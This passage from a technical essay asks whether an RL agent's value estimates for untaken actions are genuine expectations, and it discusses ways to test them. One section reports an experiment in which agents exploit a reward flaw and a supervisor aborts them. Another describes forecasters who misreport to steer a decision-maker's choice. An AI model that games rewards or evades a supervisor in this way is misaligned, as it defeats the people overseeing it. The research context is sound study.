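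Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, deal with rejected actions more directly. Their method learns the probability of an event, such as picking up a passenger, at each future step after a given action. They train it on data from exploratory behaviour because data from the agent's own policy might contain too few of the actions that policy rejects. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes that the exploration tries every action in every state infinitely often.

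They tested the method on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel, in an environment small enough for them to calculate the true probabilities. When the event was dropping off the passenger, the mean squared errors were similar, at about 0.0002 for selected actions and 0.0001 for rejected ones, but the largest error was 0.12 for selected actions and 0.44 for rejected ones. The largest error was higher for rejected actions in five of the six events. Some of this difference is expected, because each state has one selected action and several rejected ones.

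Most of the errors were underestimates, which Ruggeri and colleagues attribute partly to starting all the estimates at zero. They calculate the probability that the episode has already ended by subtracting the other probabilities from 1, so any probability missing from the others is added to it. They label this outcome "terminated/unknown" in their charts because some of its probability may reflect what the method has not learned.

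### Three conditions

Whether these explanations are right to speak of expectations depends on what an expectation is. In the sense used here, an agent's estimate for an action is a genuine expectation if it meets three conditions:

- It has a definite content. There is a fact about which action, which later behaviour and which rewards the number is about.
- It responds to evidence. If the agent's data had given better or worse reason to think well of the action, the number would have been higher or lower.
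- It has a role in choice. A large enough change in the number would change what the agent does, and a higher number would make the action more likely.

The three conditions don't require the agent to be conscious or to put its expectation into words, and they don't require the number to be accurate. The robot's estimate of 6 for Middle meets all three, although the corridor is worth 11. The estimate is about the return from going down Middle once, it would have been 16 if the two trips had returned 15 and 17, and the robot goes Left because 6 is less than 10. An engineer can therefore correctly say that the robot expects a return of 6 from Middle.

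### Standards for belief in language models

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four similar conditions for when a pattern inside a language model counts as a belief that a sentence is true: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The conditions were written for sentences that are true or false, so applying them to action values extends the proposal.

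Accuracy requires a model's beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where one would expect it to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but chose accuracy because true beliefs help explain a model's success, and because it is hard to say which falsehoods it would be reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet to believe. They say reasonableness may be the better standard for a model trained on specially selected data. The robot is closer to that case because its log contains 1,000 trips, so an engineer can list all its evidence and ask what estimate that evidence supports.

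For the robot, accuracy would mean that its estimates match its returns where it has plenty of data, as they do for Left, but this match does not show that the estimate for Right is accurate. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found a comparable failure in methods for reading beliefs from a language model's internal activity. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) note more generally that an agent's measured error covers only the situations it has experienced.

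Beliefs are coherent when they fit together. For action values, the closest equivalent is that each estimate equals the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the untaken action's estimate fails this test. The network's estimate for the untaken action was always 1.05 times its estimate for the taken one, and training ended with the two at 19.1 and 18.2. The taken action's estimate is coherent, because 1 + 0.9 × 19.1 is 18.2. The untaken action earns nothing and returns to the same state, so its estimate should be 0.9 × 19.1, or 17.2, but training never compared that number with 19.1. The true value of the taken action is 10, so its estimate is coherent but inaccurate.

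Uniformity requires that one can read a model's beliefs in the same way across different subjects. Ordinary Q-learning seems to meet this standard by design, because every output is supposed to estimate a return. After conservative training, the outputs do not meet it, because the 10 for Left is close to a return, while the −1.5 for Right includes a large penalty because that action is absent from the data.

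Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes appropriately. An engineer could run this test on a greedy robot by changing its estimate for Right from 7 to 12, and the robot would then turn right.

An estimate can have low error without being useful. Kearney and colleagues trained two predictors in the game Minecraft to estimate whether an agent could touch something in front of it. One used images. The other had a single constant input, so it could only reflect whether the agent had recently been touching a wall. The second accumulated less error on a standard measure of learning progress, but it was useless for learning the next predictions, which were whether the agent would be able to touch something if it turned left or right. Its estimate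 rose only after the agent had hit the wall, so it was not much of an expectation.

### Which later behaviour the value assumes

An action value depends on what the agent does afterwards, so its meaning is unclear until we know which later behaviour it is based on. This matters most when something else can override the agent's choices. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied such agents in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* and found that different learning methods give different values to the same action.

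In one of their experiments, an agent first chooses between a real task and a simulation of it. In either, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the real task, honest completion earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. In the simulation, they earn 0 and 1. A supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the agent's action in the real task, and the agent receives −3. The agent gets the opposite of its first choice 10% of the time.

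Suppose the agent's policy is to exploit the flaw in both places. Ignoring discounting, the values of its first choice are then as follows:

| First choice | Q-learning | Sarsa, using the executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Real task | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Simulation | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |

The maximum in Q-learning's target includes actions that the supervisor would block. Sarsa's target can use either the next action the policy picked or the one that was executed. Langlois and Everitt prove that Sarsa gives the same values as Q-learning if it uses the action its policy picked, and that only the version that uses the executed action accounts for later overrides. In all 100 training runs, the Q-learning agent chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and was stopped. The Sarsa agent that learned from executed actions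 chose the simulation.

The estimate of 2.8 is the correct value of choosing the real task in a world without a supervisor, which is what Q-learning estimates. As a forecast of what will happen to this agent, it is wrong by 5.4. It would be misleading to say that the agent expects to get away with choosing the real task, because its estimate leaves the supervisor out.

These results assume that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt point out that random exploration cannot guarantee this when a supervisor can replace the agent's choices. If the supervisor always blocks an action, the agent never executes it, however often it tries, so the estimate of the action's value is not based on any data.

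Exploration can also change what a learned value represents, even without a supervisor. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) split an agent's values into parts and showed them to people without technical training. The part for damaging friendly units was highly negative even for many actions that attacked enemies, which the paper calls the agent's "paranoia". The paper traces this to Sarsa, which learned the values while the agent was still exploring. Values learned this way can include the expected harm from the agent's random mistakes, so they can be too low for an agent that has stopped exploring, even if they are accurate for one that still explores.

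If the robot uses ordinary Q-learning, its 7 for Right is likewise an estimate of the return if nobody interferes. An engineer who wants to know what would happen under a supervisor needs a different estimate.

### What a value leaves out

Even when the later behaviour is clear, a value of 7 gives only a total. With γ = 0.9, it could stand for a reward of 7 now or a reward of about 9.6 three steps later. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that one cannot in general use an agent's values to recover the future states it expects.

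The proof uses a small example without discounting. From the start, an agent can go up or down, and each route leads to a second choice between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1. The best return is 2 by either route, so the start has a value of 2 whichever route the agent will take. Knowing only this value is therefore not enough to predict which states the agent will visit.

The theorem applies to environments with more than one optimal policy and assumes that the explanation must come from the values alone. An engineer who also has a map of the building and the robot's whole table of estimates can work out the route the robot will take, apart from ties, by following the highest estimate from each place to the next. The counterexample shows only that recovery fails in some environments, although Yau and colleagues word the theorem as if recovery failed in every environment with several optimal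 policies.

Following the map has a limitation of its own, because it shows what would happen and not which experiences produced the number. If the map shows that Right leads to a loading bay, it does not follow that the robot's 7 has anything to do with a loading bay. Yau and colleagues therefore record the missing information during training. For each state and action, they keep a "belief map", which lists how often the agent should expect to visit every state-action pair afterwards, with later visits counting for less. Whenever Q-learning updates an estimate, they update the map in the same way:

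H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + η × ( 1(s,a) + γ · H(s′,a*) − H(s,a) )

Here H(s,a) is the map for action a in state s, and a* is the action with the highest estimate in the next state s′. The term 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else. It takes the place of the reward in the ordinary update.

The action value equals the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. Yau and colleagues prove this for tables in which the values and maps start at zero and each pair has a fixed reward. The action value and the sum both start at zero, and every update changes them in the same way, so they stay equal.

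A never-tried action receives no updates, so its map stays empty and doesn't contain even the action itself. In a table that starts at zero, the robot's estimate for Right would therefore be 0. The value of a dead end that the robot has tried and that earned nothing is also 0, but its map lists the places the robot went, so the robot expects no reward there, while it has no expectation about Right.

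The same calculation can detect nonzero initial values. Suppose the maps start empty but the estimate for Right starts at 12. As in an earlier example, this raises the estimate for moving forward to 10.8. The map for moving forward contains only that move, because the map for Right is empty. The move earns no reward, so the rewards on the map add up to 0 and the whole 10.8 is unexplained.

For an action the agent has tried, a belief map can show why its expectation is wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of remembered hands. The second agent stopped drawing too early, and its map for drawing a card gave more weight to going over 21. The map for Middle would similarly contain the delays on the robot's two unlucky trips.

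The method is less reliable with deep networks. The proof no longer holds, because a network that produces belief maps starts with random weights. The network also outputs a map for every action, including those the agent has never taken, so the map for Right might show a detailed route that is no better supported by evidence than the 7. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method could attribute the wrong intention to a deep Q-network, but they obtained plausible maps for one that controlled a simulated taxi. The planned route became clearer as the taxi approached its goal.

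### An argument against expectations about untaken actions

The empty map suggests a general argument:

1. An expectation about an action answers to evidence about how that action would turn out.
2. Training gives an agent no evidence about an action it has never taken.
3. Therefore, the agent's estimate for that action is not an expectation.

The argument is valid only if "evidence" means the same thing in both premises. If it means the results of taking the action itself, the second premise is true but the first is false, because someone who has never jumped off a roof can still expect it to hurt. If it means anything that bears on how the action would turn out, the first premise is plausible. The second is then true of a table that learns each entry separately, but it can be false of a network, which may have learned something relevant from other actions. The argument therefore works for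 the table, but the network case needs further examination. The argument doesn't apply to Middle, because two trips provide a little evidence.

Generalisation is a way of using evidence the agent gathered elsewhere, rather than evidence for the 7 in itself. In the two-weight model that trained only on Left and began with weights of zero, the estimate for Right was always 0.8 times Left's return. If Left had returned 12 instead of 10, the estimate for Right would have been 9.6 instead of 8. The estimate therefore depends on data, but that data is evidence about Right only if a higher return from Left is a reason to expect a higher return from Right. It would be if the two corridors led to the same place, but the model would have made the same adjustment if they led to opposite ends of the building, as long as their features were unchanged.

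Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, reach a related conclusion by applying theories of knowledge to learned values. On a traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. They treat a prediction's accuracy as its truth, and argue that a record of accuracy alone cannot justify the prediction, because the record covers only some states and nothing in the world singles out those states as the right ones to judge it by. A robot's long record of good estimates for Left therefore does not justify its estimate for Right.

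The philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of the barn façades illustrates the problem. A driver passes through a district full of fake barns, happens to look at the only real one and believes that it is a barn. The belief is true, but the driver would have believed the same of any of the fakes. The same can happen with a model that has learned how much crowding usually lowers the return. Its estimate of 2 for Right is correct, but it would also have been 2 if the people in the corridor stepped aside for robots and the true value were 9. By this standard, the robot does not know that Right is worth 2. It can still expect a return of 2, because an expectation needs less support than knowledge does.

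The argument does not depend on the estimate being false. If the programmer had happened to start the entry for Right at 2, the estimate would be exactly correct and the argument would still apply. So another reply, that false beliefs are still beliefs, does not answer the argument, although it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for false beliefs, since a model that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value to a sentence.

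A harder version of this reply is that people hold prejudices that no evidence would change, and we still call these beliefs. If so, the first premise is too strong. But we have other evidence of what a prejudiced person believes, because a prejudice shows up in what they say and in many different choices. The main reason to read an action value as a forecast is that training is supposed to make it one, and that reason is gone if training never affected the value in a relevant way.

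A number can guide a robot's choice without being a forecast. This answers the remaining reply, which is that the number guides choice and that guiding choice is what expectations are for. A greedy robot does pass over Right because 7 is less than 10. But it would also avoid the right-hand corridor if a programmer set the entry to −1,000 to keep it out, and nobody would conclude from this that the robot expected to lose 1,000.

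The estimate's role in choice also does not fully support the claim that the robot expects a specific number from Right. If the robot is greedy, its preference for Left fits "does not expect Right to beat Left" as well as it fits "expects 7 from Right". The exact number matters more under Boltzmann exploration. With a temperature of 1 and estimates of 10 for Left and 6 for Middle, the robot would turn right on about one visit in 21 if its estimate for Right were 7, and on about one in 3,000 if it were 2.

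Some estimates play no role in choosing actions. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the agent walked past the place its critic valued most because a separate actor chose its moves. An agent trained with IQL never uses its estimates for unrecorded actions. Such an estimate may change with relevant evidence, and an engineer may find it informative, but it is not an expectation the agent acts on.

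### Hard cases

Suppose the 7 is the initial value in a table. It affects which action the agent chooses, and its place in the table shows what it is meant to estimate. One could compare it to a Bayesian's prior, an expectation formed before any trials. Like a prior, it would change with new evidence. With a learning rate of 0.1, taking Right once and getting a return of 2 would move it to 6.5.

But a good prior also reflects indirect evidence. If the robot had been down a hundred similar corridors and all of them had returned about 2, a Bayesian who thought the corridors were alike would expect about 2 from Right, but the table would still contain 7. So the 7 is a default that the robot acts on until it learns something, not yet an expectation. It would be an expectation if the programmer had set it to the average return of another robot's trips down Right, because it would then rest on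 relevant evidence, much as a person can expect a road to be slow because a friend said so.

A value that the training loss has lowered also fails the evidence condition, but for a different reason. Conservative training gave Right a value of −1.5, which depends on the data, but only on the absence of right turns. A careful driver may avoid an unmapped road without expecting it to be bad. The robot may avoid Right in the same way, so the −1.5 is no reason to think that it expects a loss.

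A sound inference from similar actions can meet all three conditions. In the earlier example, trips down Left and down a crowded corridor at another junction together set the estimate for Right at 2. If the other corridor had returned −2 instead of −4, the estimate for Right would have been 3.5, so the estimate moves in the right direction in response to evidence about crowding. If the robot chooses greedily, it also uses the estimate in choosing. We can then say that the robot expects a return of 2 from a corridor it has never entered.

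The condition can also be met to varying degrees. A robot arm that has often pushed with 5.0 newtons has good evidence about pushing with 5.1 newtons, less about 7, and perhaps none about 50. There is no exact force at which its estimates stop being expectations.

It is harder to judge whether an estimate is an expectation when two training runs disagree. In the two-weight model, one run gave 8 for Right and the other gave 11, though both had trained on the same trips. Disagreement alone does not rule out that these numbers are expectations, because two people with the same evidence can expect different things if they started with different assumptions.

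If Left's return is L and the initial weights are w₁ and w₂, the final estimate for Right is 0.8L − 0.3w₁ + 0.6w₂. The first term depends on the trips and is the same in both runs. If Left's returns are relevant to Right, this term could count as an expectation that Right will be roughly as good as Left. The other two terms, which the trips did not affect, add a total of 0 in one run and 3 in the other.

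That 3 makes the second robot turn right. It would go Left only if Left returned more than 15, and that threshold depends on an initial weight of 5 that the computer drew at random. The robot's estimate of 11 does explain its choice. But an engineer who said that the robot had learned to expect more from Right than from Left would be crediting its training with a difference that came from the random initial weight.

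## How to test an estimate for an untaken action

The checks that take the least work also give the weakest evidence. An engineer can often use the log and the network to find out where an estimate like the 11 came from, but usually needs returns from the corridor itself to find out whether it is accurate.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest check is to count how often the agent took the action in that state. The robot's log has 998 trips down Left, two down Middle and none down Right. The engineer couldn't tell from the estimates alone, 6 for Middle and 7 for Right, that the first is based on very little data and the second on none.

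The precision of an average also depends on the number of returns in it. If single returns have a standard deviation of 5, the average of n returns has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of 5/√n. That is about 0.16 for Left and 3.5 for Middle. If the robot had explored more and taken Middle on 1% of 1,000 visits, it would have 10 returns and a standard error of about 1.6, which is still too large to distinguish Middle's true value of 11 from Left's 10. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take 100 returns from Middle, or 10,000 visits at the same rate.

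The engineer shouldn't calculate the standard deviation from Middle's two trips alone, because two returns are a very poor guide to the spread. The returns of 5 and 7 happen to be close together, which gives a standard error of only 1 and suggests a value between 4 and 8. The usual 95% interval for so small a sample is much wider, from about −7 to 19.

Bootstrapping can make the estimate for a well-covered action depend on untested actions in later states, so the engineer also needs counts for the actions the policy would take afterwards.

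With continuous actions, exact counts are nearly always zero, so the engineer can fit a density model, which estimates how common recorded actions close to a given one are in similar states. A push of 5.1 newtons would get a high density if the data contain many pushes of about 5.0, and a push of 50 would get a low one. The result depends on what the model treats as similar, and a corridor to the right that looks like a hundred recorded ones may still lead somewhere else.

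Engineers can use low coverage to identify estimates that need further checks. These estimates may still be right, since a network can generalise correctly from other corridors.

### Comparing checkpoints

Engineers often save a network's weights at intervals during training, so comparing an estimate across these checkpoints takes almost no extra work. Suppose that, over the last few checkpoints of a run on a fixed log, the estimate for Left stays within 0.1 of 10 while the estimate for Right goes from 7 to 8.4 to 5.9. The log contains no new evidence about Right, so the engineer should not rely on any one of these values. Policy churn makes this check especially useful for actions whose estimates are close to the highest.

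An estimate that stays the same across checkpoints is much weaker evidence. In a table, the entry for Right would be 7 at every checkpoint because nothing changes it. In the two-weight model that started from (0, 5), the estimate for Right settles at 11 because every later checkpoint includes the same contribution from the initial weights.

### Comparing networks from different seeds

Training again from different random weights removes that shared starting point. In the two-weight model, different initial weights led to estimates of 7, 8 and 11 for Right but always 10 for Left, which is good evidence that the log determines only the estimate for Left. The check can take a lot of computing time for large agents. Nagarajan and colleagues needed 2 to 3.5 days on a graphics processor for each Atari run, so running one game with five different seeds would take 10 to 17.5 processor-days.

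Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret because the networks can share an error, for example when their initial weights are small. If each of the two weights starts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the final estimates for Right have a standard deviation of only 0.07 around 8. Nearly all the networks would agree to within 0.2, and all would be wrong by about 6. The engineer can make the check more demanding by starting some networks with high estimates for Right and others with low ones. This would still not reveal an error that comes from the model's design, such as the mistaken assumption about crowding in the earlier example.

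The networks can also share misleading data. Every network will estimate Middle's value at about 6, whatever its seed, because they all train on the same two unlucky trips. Training each network on a random resample of the log helps a little, because about 14% of resamples would contain no trips down Middle, and the estimates from those networks would probably scatter. But however many resamples the engineer drew, any average of the recorded returns for Middle would still lie between 5 and 7, below its true value of 11.

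For this check, the engineer should train the networks separately and without the ensemble penalties of some offline methods, which would affect their spread.

### Why a low Bellman error is not enough

A small Bellman error on the log does not guarantee that the estimates are nearly correct. The Bellman error measures whether the estimates are consistent with each other. It is the difference between an estimate and the average of its target, r + γ · Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the next action under the policy in question. If it is zero for every state and action, all the estimates are correct, but the log has no data on the untaken action.

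Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this does not follow. Let the value error be the estimate minus the true value. Then

Bellman error at (s,a) = value error at (s,a) − γ × average value error at (s′,a′)

The Bellman error can be small even when the value estimates are far off, because errors of the same sign on the two sides of the Bellman equation largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, if every estimate is too high by 100, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. If each estimate is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is also 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that an average Bellman error of 1 at this discount allows an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

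That range applies when the Bellman error covers everything the policy would do, but gaps in the data remove even this limit. Suppose the robot's estimate for Right is R, a number above 10, and its estimate for moving forward to the junction is 0.9 × R. The Bellman error for moving forward is then zero whether R is 14 or 14,000. The engineer cannot calculate the Bellman error for Right itself, because the log contains no reward or next state for it. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if the policy can reach a state-action pair missing from the data, infinitely many wrong sets of estimates have zero Bellman error on the data.

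They also tested this with five simulated robots, evaluating an expert policy from data produced by noisier versions of it. They compared Bellman residual minimisation, which adjusts the estimates to reduce the Bellman error directly, with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains them towards targets held fixed during each update. The table gives the results for the noisiest data, in which half the actions were random. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is a fraction of the average true value.

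| Robot | Bellman error, residual minimisation | Value error, residual minimisation | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

Residual minimisation had a Bellman error more than 100 times lower on every robot, but its estimates were about twice as far from the true values, or further. On HalfCheetah, its Bellman error fell from 2.02 to 0.09 as the data became noisier, while its value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50.

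The Bellman error is still useful in some cases. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, among networks trained by the same method, it correlated strongly with the value error when measured on data from the policy being evaluated. A large Bellman error also shows that at least one of the estimates involved is wrong. But data from the agent's own policy contain few or no examples of an action it rarely or never takes, so a small Bellman error on those data does not show that the robot's estimate of 7 is accurate.

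### Using returns from the log

If the log contains the action, the engineer can compare the estimate with the returns that followed. This is a stronger check than any of the previous ones because the returns are evidence from outside the network. But after taking the action, the robots in the log may not have followed the policy that the estimate describes.

Importance weighting corrects for this difference. It multiplies each recorded return by the probability of the recorded choices under the policy of interest, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. Suppose the estimate for Middle assumes a greedy policy afterwards, but the robots in the log chose at random among three actions 10% of the time, so they took the greedy action with probability 0.933 at each later step. On a trip with 20 later choices, the probability that all were greedy is 0.933²⁰, or about 25%. Such trips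 get a weight of about 4, and the rest get zero. Of ten trips down Middle, only two or three would count, and the standard error would rise from 1.6 to about 3.2.

Weighting can also correct the bias against abandoned actions. Suppose the robot always tries Middle on its first two visits, then takes it with a probability that depends on its luck so far. If the log records that probability at every visit, the engineer can divide each return from Middle by it. An exploratory trip that had a 1 in 300 chance then gets a weight of 300. Over many possible histories, these heavily weighted trips make up for the trips that bad luck prevented. A purely greedy robot that has stopped taking Middle makes no such trips, so the bias remains.

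Logs of human drivers do not record the probability of each action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, analyse the same kind of weighting as a way to score forecasts. Their proof requires every action to have some chance of being taken, and whoever scores the forecasts must know the probabilities or have an unbiased estimator of the weights. They say it is unclear whether such an estimator exists.

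No weighting can help with Right, because the log contains no returns for it.

### Forcing the action

The most direct check is to make the agent take the action and see what return follows. With a simulator, the engineer can do this as follows:

1. Save the state at the junction and switch off learning.
2. Make the robot go Right once.
3. Return control to the policy that the estimate describes.
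4. Add up the discounted rewards until the episode ends.
5. Restore the saved state, repeat, and compare the average return with the estimate.

Ten runs would be enough to reject the estimate of 7. Their average return would be about 2, with a standard error of 1.6, so the estimate would be more than three standard errors too high. Ten runs down Middle would also be enough to reject the estimate of 6, but not to show that Middle is better than Left. That would take about 100 runs, or fewer if the simulator can repeat the same carts and crowds for both corridors. If the paired returns then had a correlation of 0.9, about 20 pairs would be enough, because most of the random variation would cancel out.

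The third step matters because the return depends on what the robot does afterwards, as in the example of the key and the door. If the estimate comes from Q-learning, the engineer should let the robot act greedily after the forced move, without random exploration. Even then, a disappointing return could mean that the corridor is poor or that the robot acts badly in it because it has never been there.

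Restoring a state can require more than restoring what the agent observes. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) restarted MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, from states in a dataset. Changing the numbers the agent observes did not change the underlying state, so the positions and velocities of the simulated body had to be set by hand. At the junction, a simulator that restored the robot's camera image but put the carts somewhere else would test the action in a different state.

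Such a test can miss a bad action. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), a language model agent repaired faults in an emulated computer network. To value a recorded action, the researchers rebuilt the network, injected the faults again, replayed the earlier actions and let the agent continue. They did this four times from each state and scored the action by how much the agent's rate of completing the repair changed between the states before and after it. This took 544 continuations for 102 actions. All 19 actions that a separate replay had identified as harmful scored zero.

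The researchers explain that the outcome was already close to determined by the time such an action occurred. An action cannot lower the success rate much if the agent would almost certainly have failed anyway. Four continuations also give a coarse measurement. If an action cuts the chance of success from 5% to 0%, the four continuations before it will all fail 81% of the time, and the action will then score zero. That zero may be nearly right for this agent's return, but it doesn't mean the action was safe for a more capable agent.

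### Scoring forecasts about options nobody chose

Research on forecasting has a close parallel to the missing returns for Right. Suppose a manager asks experts to forecast how well each option would turn out, chooses the one with the best forecast, and pays the experts for accuracy. The manager never learns how the other options would have turned out, so he can't score the forecasts for them.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the consequences with a choice between two developers. The current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the right figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting A's forecast. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. The expert can earn more by also pushing B's forecast below 70%, so that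 the manager hires A.

Even without an earlier forecast to improve on, an expert may prefer options that are easier to predict. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. If the expert forecasts honestly, the manager chooses the better option and the expert's average squared error is 0.25. If the expert instead claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses the other one and the error falls to about 0.19. The forecast for the chosen option is correct, and the false forecast is never checked because the manager doesn't choose that option. Boeken and colleagues distinguish observational correctness, which applies to forecasts for options that could be chosen, from counterfactual correctness, which applies to forecasts for options that could not.

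Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring system can make honesty about every option the uniquely best strategy only if every option has some chance of being selected. If two experts disagree only about an option that has no chance, any given report earns them the same score on average, so the same reports are best for both. Their honest reports differ, so honesty can't be the single best strategy for each.

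One solution is to choose actions partly at random and divide each forecast's score by the chance of choosing the action that was taken. Suppose the robot takes Right on 1% of visits, and a forecaster predicts 7 when the true average is 2. The error of 5 adds 25 to the average squared error on those visits. Dividing by 0.01 raises this to 2,500, which averages 25 over all visits, the same as if the robot always went Right. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that forecasters don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that none is zero.

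In Q-learning, too, an estimate for an untaken action gets no score. The remedy is again importance weighting, which divides each score by the chance that the action is selected. Q-learning does not set its estimates to earn a score, so there is no incentive to mislead.

### Joint scoring rules

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to choose the best action without randomising. The method scores each of two or more forecasters on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If the decision-maker chooses a more predictable action, every forecaster's accuracy rises equally and the gain cancels, so no forecaster benefits from steering the choice.

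In one version, the decision-maker compares actions by their most favourable forecasts and chooses the action with the highest. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker chooses the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. A forecaster loses nothing by being honest about the other actions, but may not gain anything either.

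At the junction, suppose two forecasters predict the average return from each corridor and are scored on squared error. If both predict 6 for Middle, the mistake cannot last, because either can raise its forecast to 11, get the robot to go there, and beat the other by 25 on average. If both predict 7 for Right, the mistake can persist. Correcting the forecast to 2 doesn't improve a forecaster's score, because the robot still won't go Right. To get the robot to go there, a forecaster would have to predict more than 11, and its error would then be over 9, compared with its rival's 5.

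A forecast below −7 for Right could not last, because a rival could predict slightly more than 11 and still be closer to the truth. By the same reasoning, the forecasts for Left must lie between 9 and 11. With this scoring, the error in the forecast for an unchosen action can be as large as the gap in value between that action and the best one, so the forecasts are least reliable for the worst actions.

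Hudson shows that if a decision-maker chooses at random among acceptable actions, honesty becomes strictly best for forecasts about all of those actions. The decision-maker can still give catastrophic actions zero probability. Honesty becomes strictly best for every action if the decision-maker instead always chooses an action on which the forecasters disagree. But if the forecasts were slightly noisy, the forecasters would disagree about every action and the choice would be arbitrary.

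The proofs assume that the forecasters reach an equilibrium and that they all know the true probabilities of each outcome. The second assumption matters more for an untaken action. Two networks trained on the robot's log might both output 7 for Right when the correct value is 2, because the log lacks trips where the robot went Right. Joint scoring removes a reason to misreport, but no scoring rule can make the networks output a value that neither has learned.

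Hudson also trained neural networks as forecasters in a small artificial task with eight actions and eight outcomes. Joint scoring made the forecasts more accurate across all actions but less accurate for the chosen action. In the main experiment, the decision-maker's rule gave every action some chance of being chosen, so the results do not show what happens to forecasts for actions that are never taken. Hudson reports no major change in a further check where only actions of above-median value could be chosen.

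### When the action is dangerous

Suppose Right leads to a staircase that would wreck the robot, so the true value of going Right is −1,000. If the robot goes Right on 1% of visits, its average return per visit falls from 10 to about −0.1. Lowering the chance to 1 in 100,000 makes the average loss per visit negligible, but collecting ten returns from going Right would then take about a million visits and wreck a robot each time.

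Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker's worst-case loss has no limit if an option's chance of being chosen can approach zero, because the scores are divided by that chance. They also doubt that people would keep a promise to choose at random, since a manager who knows which developer is faster will want to hire the faster one. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still treats this as a known limitation for anyone who always follows the best-looking advice and sees only the result of the chosen action.

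Testing can lead to worse decisions even when no single action is dangerous. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a government that makes repeated decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees results only for what the government does, and wants to identify which side is better informed. When both sides choose at the same time, a test based on average scores can identify the better-informed side. But with two options, no such test can also guarantee more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and choosing at random already achieves half. The result assumes that both sides care only about passing the test, so the government makes worse decisions to look better informed.

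Hudson's approach of excluding catastrophic actions seems the natural compromise, but it requires someone to identify those actions first. If the robot's estimate for Right is 7, the corridor looks safe enough to test, although the true value is −1,000. If conservative training has lowered the estimate to −1.5, the corridor looks worse, but for reasons unrelated to the staircase. The decision to run the test should therefore rest on other evidence, such as a map of the building.

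Testing in a simulator avoids the damage if the simulator's designers knew about the staircase. A model learned from the robot's log would not include the staircase, because no trip went that way. An engineer can also run a partial test by stopping the robot after ten steps down the corridor. This replaces the first ten predicted rewards with real ones, and the estimate for everything after that is discounted to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full size. If the staircase is on the eleventh step, the robot survives the test, but the engineer does not find out about the staircase.
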